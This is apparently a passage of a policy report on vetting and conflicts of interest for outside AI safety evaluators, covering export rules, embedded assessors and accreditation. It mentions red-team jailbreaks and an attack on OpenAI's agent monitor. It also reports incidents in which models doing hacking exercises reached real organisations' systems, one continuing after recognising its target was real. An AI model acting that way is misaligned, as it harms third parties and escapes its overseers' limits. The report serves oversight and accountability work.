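AISI's difficulties continued with the next model, Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched it on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times' reporting, says that nobody had confirmed the suspicion and that Anthropic declined to comment. At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra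 before its release, so not every developer was excluding the institute in early September.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test either company's new models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep them from British testers until the United States had finished its own review. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, so it remained unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume permanent access to it.

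### How a test can become an export

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, called a "deemed export". Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article, points out that defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

AI testing complicates the rule because nobody knows in advance what a model will produce. Suppose a developer in San Francisco asks a French chemist to find out whether an unreleased model can help make a nerve agent. If the model answers with production details that the government controls, the developer may have exported them to France, even though the chemist never left San Francisco. Because this depends on the particular answer, one reply may require a licence even if the previous hundred were refusals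 or vague replies that raised no problem. The tests that matter most for safety are also the most likely to cause this, because they are meant to draw out dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking knowledge.

Two sets of rules may apply. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data. A developer can't always predict which set a model's answer will fall under. The Commerce rules allow some releases to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but they have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, and the developer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government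 decides. A week-long test could easily be over before the decision arrives.

Just Security recommends that developers log what people ask and what the model answers. Other industries need only record who opened which file, but a model can create controlled information that was never in a file. The logs would then contain that information too, so the developer would also have to consider the nationality of whoever reviews them. Outside firms face a similar problem with automated tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may make a deemed export if foreign employees or contractors can use a controlled model indirectly through its systems. An American evaluation firm could make one if its software passed a model's answers to a foreign colleague in the same office.

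The June order went further by treating access to the model itself as an export, whatever the answers contained. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this surprised lawyers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule that Lutnick cited is tied to particular countries, but he used it to require licences worldwide.

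Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may have little reason to decide whether it had the power to impose them. Just Security warns that the government could do the same to any developer's next model. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which the department would publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it. Developers could then at least plan which testers to use before a model was finished.

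### Checks that increase with access

Just Security proposes that developers manage these risks with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The plan includes personnel vetting, and how much vetting a person receives depends on the harm their access could cause.

| What the person can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
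| Ordinary work, as most employees do | Citizenship or immigration status, and a search of official lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or run chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking evaluations | A deeper review of "substantive contacts" with certain foreign countries |
| Move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, and for the most sensitive roles a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from government security clearances |

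The middle check comes from an ITAR provision under which nationality alone doesn't disqualify a person. The employer instead looks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk. For the top level, Just Security refers to the US security clearance guidelines, which consider factors including foreign influence, preference for another country, and financial vulnerability.

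The proposal is for employees, but its levels would also suit outside testers. Most people who red-team an unreleased model would fall in the middle. A tester who receives a model with its safeguards removed should go through the top-level check, because they can get the same answers as someone who can remove the safeguards. This applies even though the three access levels described earlier would place that tester lowest.

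A review of contacts is fairer than a ban on foreigners, though the difference may be small for some people. A researcher who grew up in China and phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If a reviewer counts that against her, she will probably fail for much the same reason as she would under a nationality rule. The reviewer would need to ask what the contact involves, such as whether a relative works for a security service or whether anyone has asked about her job. NSABB's doubts about treating foreign contacts as a warning sign would still apply.

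Developers should also ask citizens the same questions. An American with undisclosed income from a foreign company may be a greater risk than a Canadian with none, and a check that applies only to foreigners would miss the American.

### Government help and secret reports

A private company has few ways to investigate somebody's foreign ties. The government offered to help a week before it restricted Anthropic's models. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", joint red-team exercises and sharing intelligence about threats.

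This could give developers something like the FBI's check on laboratory staff. But the offer is only a few words in a list. The memorandum sets no standard for the checks and doesn't specify whether outside testers qualify as well as employees. It also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a tester who lost work after a bad report could not use it to challenge the decision.

California law also matters, because most leading American developers have their headquarters there. An employer in the state that hires an outside firm to write an investigative report on someone for employment purposes must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the person's written permission. The person may also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements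 can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He believes a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it is about, presumably because a spy would learn what investigators had noticed.

Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation on access. It also suggests that Congress could override the California requirements for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would protect investigators' sources, but an innocent person would find it harder to correct an error. An investigator might confuse two people with the same name, or mistake an old research partnership for a current one. The person could spot this in the report under California's rules, but under the proposal they might learn only that the developer had reversed its decision about them.

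A compromise would be to tell a rejected tester the general reason, such as a financial tie to a particular country, without revealing how the government knew. Someone outside the original investigation could then consider the tester's reply. A spy would learn a little from this, but the developer would already have refused them access.

### Clearances and government testers

The United States generally grants security clearances only to its citizens. Britain can clear foreigners, but it normally expects them to have lived in the country for several years, so that officials have records to check. A residence requirement is easier to defend than a nationality requirement because it concerns how much the government can find out about someone, but it still excludes a skilled jailbreaker who has always lived in Brazil.

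A government can put a foreigner in charge of sensitive testing, as Britain has done at AISI. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which reprints a New York Times article, describes the head of AISI's red team, Xander Davies, as a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. As an American, Davies was not a foreign national under the June order, but giving him one of the models in London would still have been an export to Britain.

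AISI employs about 100 people from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, whereas CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The figures may cover different periods, but the British institute is clearly larger. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. If American developers keep new models from AISI, they lose a tester that their own government would struggle to replace.

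Some tests require a security clearance. For example, a tester has to know a secret about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model has revealed it. A clearance matters much less for testing whether a filter blocks a forbidden question, which Anthropic has asked anonymous members of the public to do. Requiring clearance for all pre-release testing would limit developers to people who have worked for a government or one of its contractors, few of whom will also be good at jailbreaks.

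Memorandum 11 might eventually widen this group. In it, Trump also told officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. If the government cleared members in advance, developers could perhaps call on them for short tests, although the reserve is meant to support federal work.

### Foreign experts and the risk of excluding them

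There are good reasons to worry about some foreign testers. A government can threaten the family of a citizen who works abroad. If a tester copies a model's weights and goes home, American courts may have no way to reach that tester. The damage would be greatest if the weights went to a hostile intelligence service, which would have the computers and staff to make full use of them.

Nationality is nevertheless a crude way to find the people who would do this. The North Korean operative whom KnowBe4 hired had posed as an American, so a rule against foreigners would have stopped him only if the company had detected his false identity. Larry Wayne Harris and Bruce Ivins, from the laboratory cases, were both Americans. A nationality rule alone would not have prevented any of these cases, though they are too few to show whether Americans or foreigners are more likely to betray a developer.

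Excluding foreigners could deprive American developers of much of the available talent. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent and found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. If American developers turn these people away, their main alternative is China, whose government is recruiting them.

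These figures overstate how many people a nationality rule would exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens, and some Americans studied abroad. The figures also describe people who write research papers, who may differ from people who are good at breaking safeguards. Seventy per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

We can apply the earlier model of pool size to that limit. If a ban cut a pool of 300 testers by 70 per cent, to 90, the chance of finding a particular flaw would fall from 95 to 60 per cent, and the chance of a leak from 26 to 9 per cent. If the ban removed only 30 per cent of the pool, the chance of finding the flaw would be 88 per cent and the chance of a leak 19 per cent. In this model, a random cut of the same size would reduce leaks just as much. The ban would do better than a random cut only if foreigners were more likely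 to leak than Americans, and no public data establish that they are.

A developer may reasonably accept such a loss to protect weights, because few people need them and a theft is irreversible. It can also reduce the loss by investigating individuals instead of excluding a whole nationality. But most red teaming doesn't involve weights, and there the loss from a blanket ban is too large for an uncertain benefit. Just Security recommends a narrower exclusion for people whom the law would bar from receiving weapons data. A Chinese national might have to stay out of evaluations designed to draw out weapons information but could still work on the model in other ways.

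Developers could keep even more foreign testers by using harmless questions. If a filter blocks a harmless stand-in, such as the mustard recipe suggested earlier, a tester of any nationality can try to get past it, because a successful answer contains nothing that needs an export licence. This would work under the ordinary rules on deemed exports, but not under an order like the one in June, which restricted the models themselves.

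## Conflicts of interest and the screening of outside evaluation firms

An American evaluator who owns shares in an AI company might have a reason to play down a flaw in that company's model, and a nationality test would not detect this. Such conflicts became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and can examine its training and internal records as well as its finished models. Each company chooses its own evaluators, so it can exclude people who would criticise it as well as those who would steal or leak.

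### From promises to contracts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed it, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that evaluators still have no uniform set of rules.

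The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

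Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation, with details unsettled in October | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months |
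| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

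OpenAI said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. That is far more than most testers in the earlier cases could see, but less than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

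### OpenAI's control over people and information

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest public account of how a developer vets embedded evaluators. OpenAI must "review and approve" each member of Transluce's team before the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce doesn't describe the checks, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI looks at criminal records, shareholdings or past writing. Transluce also doesn't say who could remove an approved person once the pilot has begun.

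OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

The limits on conversation are tighter than those on documents. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can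 ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These limits protect OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but a worried employee's account is often most useful when there is no other written record of it.

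Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared, but an employee deciding whether to talk to Apollo will probably remember the dismissals.

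Reuters reports that two further controls were under discussion in October. One would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which is an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule. The other would have a developer's staff observe embedded teams at work. This would make theft harder, but would also show the developer what the evaluators were looking for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead recommend a secure environment in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests. A developer could get most of the protection it needs by supplying the computers and checking what leaves the building, without observing the work.

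### What a conflict-of-interest declaration should cover

A conflict-of-interest declaration is meant to guard against both biased findings and misuse of access, and a single tie can create both risks. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a rival company might exaggerate a model's flaws and also share useful confidential information with that company.

Payment is the most obvious source of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues say that fees must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its findings are harsh. They suggest limiting how much of a firm's income comes from one client, and note that other industries typically use a threshold of 10 or 15 per cent.

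Those thresholds would be hard to meet in AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a fairly thorough audit might cost $1 million or more. A firm that charged a client $1 million would need total income of $10 million to keep that client at 10 per cent of its income, or about $6.7 million to keep it at 15 per cent. If the firm audited only the six companies that signed the White House accord and charged them equally, each would provide nearly 17 per cent of its income, so it would need other kinds of customer or a higher limit.

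A large company can meet such a limit and still have a serious conflict. Anthropic's fee for evaluation would be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue, but the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A report that damaged confidence in Anthropic's models could hurt that business. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet that condition. The partnership doesn't show that Faculty's staff will be lenient, but readers of their report will have to trust that they weren't.

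The declaration should also cover free goods. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. Refusing fees removes the most direct pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access, without which it couldn't do this kind of work.

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even when no one pays a fee. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from directly owning shares in the company being audited, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They don't propose a complete ban because many experts on advanced AI hold such shares, and former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs. Reuters notes that both developers may soon sell shares to the public. Besides the risk of biased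 findings, an evaluator who knew about an unpublished safety failure could then profit by trading on it.

Past and future jobs can bias evaluators for or against a company. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or resent them, and a current evaluator may want the company to hire them. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. OpenAI's protocols include these periods and conflict disclosures. Because few people have the necessary skills, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do a specific technical job on an audit that somebody else leads.

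An offer to buy an evaluation firm can create the same conflict of interest as a promised job. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If true, the refusal suggests that Goodfire is independent. But an evaluator should disclose any such talks, including failed ones, because the buyer may return with a better offer.

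Personal ties are the hardest conflicts to write rules for. An evaluator married to a safety researcher at OpenAI has an obvious conflict when assessing that researcher's work. An old friendship might matter just as much, and AI safety is a small field in which many people know one another. A sensible declaration would cover partners, close relatives, housemates and anyone whose work the evaluator will judge. In most cases the firm could then give the affected work to a colleague instead of excluding the evaluator from the whole job.

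A spy would lie on a conflict-of-interest form, but a false declaration still gives the developer a clear ground for ending access and is easier to prove than bad intentions.

### Which of the rules are binding

Most of the rules now in circulation bind only those who choose to accept them.

| Rule | What it provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody legally; the signatories made voluntary pledges |
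| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access for evaluators, normally for at least 20 business days | Developers that sign it |
| AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard | Minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including disclosure of conflicts | Those who adopt it |
| METR's rule on payment | No compensation for evaluations | METR, by its own choice |
| OpenAI's agreement with Transluce | OpenAI approves staff; disputes can go to a board committee | The two parties |

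AEF-1 is the closest thing to a common rule for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI, and say it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Charnock and colleagues quote it as also requiring that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", though what counts as "sufficient" is very much open to argument. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This will show readers where those conditions fell short, but disclosure alone won't oblige OpenAI to improve them.

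Contracts bind more firmly, and they can restrict disclosure. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anyone comparing evaluators would want to know whether their contracts contain similar clauses. That is a good reason to publish the terms, as Transluce and Apollo have done in part.

Charnock and colleagues include personnel screening among the safeguards for evaluators who work on a developer's premises, alongside escorts and rooms for reading documents. They borrow these safeguards from other industries, where companies routinely let auditors see valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues add the "clean team" used in company mergers, a group that may read confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that access would create a conflict. An evaluation firm with several clients could set up a separate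 team for each, if it has enough people.

### The Irregular incidents

Background checks and conflict-of-interest declarations would not have prevented the worst known failures involving an outside evaluation firm. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model got into the real systems of outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, and all involved test environments run by the evaluation firm Irregular.

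The models were doing hacking exercises against invented targets. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies and a configuration mistake. Anthropic doesn't report a disloyal tester at either company.

The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner.

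OpenAI reported a very similar error, mentioned earlier, in a test that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models. In both companies' accounts, a model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with an invented target. A firm's experience with other developers might recommend it to a new client, but when several developers rely on the same firm, one faulty setup can affect all of them.

Screening a firm therefore has to include its equipment and procedures. A developer could ask for evidence that a test environment is isolated, agree in writing which company is responsible for keeping it isolated, and have a third party try to break out of it. Checks on individual staff would still be worthwhile, since an evaluator who wanted to attack a real organisation could pass the attack off as the same kind of accident. Logs would help to detect both accidents and deliberate attacks.

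The investigation involved a conflict of interest. Anthropic conducted it with Irregular and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave. That may be right, but it is also the more convenient conclusion for a company that sells the models. In the four runs that affected one of the organisations, the model recognised that its target was real and continued. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts, which addresses the conflict better than a declaration of interest would have.

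### Can developers keep out their critics?

A company that approves each of its examiners can reject one who might be inconvenient and cite security as the reason. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate. The magazine has its own conflict of interest, since it discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check its main facts against the evaluators' published terms.

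There is no public evidence that OpenAI has rejected an assessor for being critical, and its choice of METR suggests that it is willing to accept critical ones. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Less than a month later, OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise unhappy with the arrangement, considers all four assessors good choices.

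But an improper rejection would be hard to detect. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access, but hasn't made the same promise about rejected staff. If one of the three dismissed OpenAI employees joined an evaluation firm, OpenAI could reject that person on grounds of confidentiality. The decision would be reasonable from OpenAI's point of view, but it would also exclude someone who knew where to look for problems. OpenAI had a similarly defensible reason in 2022 for dropping Nathan Labenz, the GPT-4 tester who took his concerns to a board member.

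A developer can also admit its critics but limit them to a narrow question. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Limiting the scope probably protects a company from criticism more effectively than rejecting individuals, and attracts less attention.

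Conflict-of-interest rules that treat opinions as conflicts could be used to exclude evaluators for their views. A researcher who has called for a pause in AI development may let that view affect her judgement, and so may one who thinks the risks are exaggerated, but neither has a financial or personal tie. A developer that rejects the first and accepts the second gets a biased panel without breaking any rule on shares or payment. Declarations should therefore cover only ties, and readers can use the published methods and evidence to check whether an evaluator's opinions biased the work. A hostile evaluator's errors are also easier to catch, because the developer has a strong reason to point them out but little reason to correct a report that is too favourable.

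### Accreditation, reasons and appeals

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would give developers less say over who audits them. Auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add others in fields such as biosecurity. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, so skilled jailbreakers could take part without studying audit methods.

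Accreditation would make it harder for a developer to reject an evaluator as unqualified, since an outside body would already have approved them. It wouldn't stop the developer from choosing the most sympathetic accredited firm. To prevent that, the oversight body would have to assign the auditors, or at least offer a short list. Ideally, someone other than the developer would also pay them, and Brundage and colleagues would require this for the two most demanding kinds of audit. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but in October Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was still telling CNBC that the problem was "as always" money.

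The body could also fall under the industry's influence and exclude critics itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a substantial share of its board come from outside both AI and auditing, and that several governments have a role. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business or influence if audits became standard. The paper lists their employers, and its proposals would restrict those organisations as well as help them.

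Written reasons would be quicker to introduce, because a developer could promise them in its next contract. A short explanation such as "owns shares in a competitor" would reveal nothing secret, and the firm could correct it if it was wrong. "Security concerns" alone would be less satisfactory, but it would be informative if the same company gave that reason for five out of six candidates. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to count a refusal of access against the company in their conclusions if the company doesn't justify it adequately (an "adverse inference"). An evaluation firm could treat an unexplained refusal of its staff in the same way.

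An appeal needs to go to someone who did not make the original decision. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions "or other conditions" to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. It is unclear whether this covers a rejected member of staff. The committee is part of the foundation's board, so it is more independent than the managers who run the programme, but it is not independent of OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues prefer outside mediation for disputes about access, and arbitration when the auditor and company can't agree.

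Time is the main practical obstacle to appealing a developer's refusal of an evaluator. If an appeal took three weeks, half of Transluce's six-week pilot would be over before the person could start. The firm could send the developer its evaluators' names a month in advance, and the developer would have one week to object in writing. The firm would send a substitute while a mediator considered the objection. Its final report would state how many people the developer had refused and why, in general terms.
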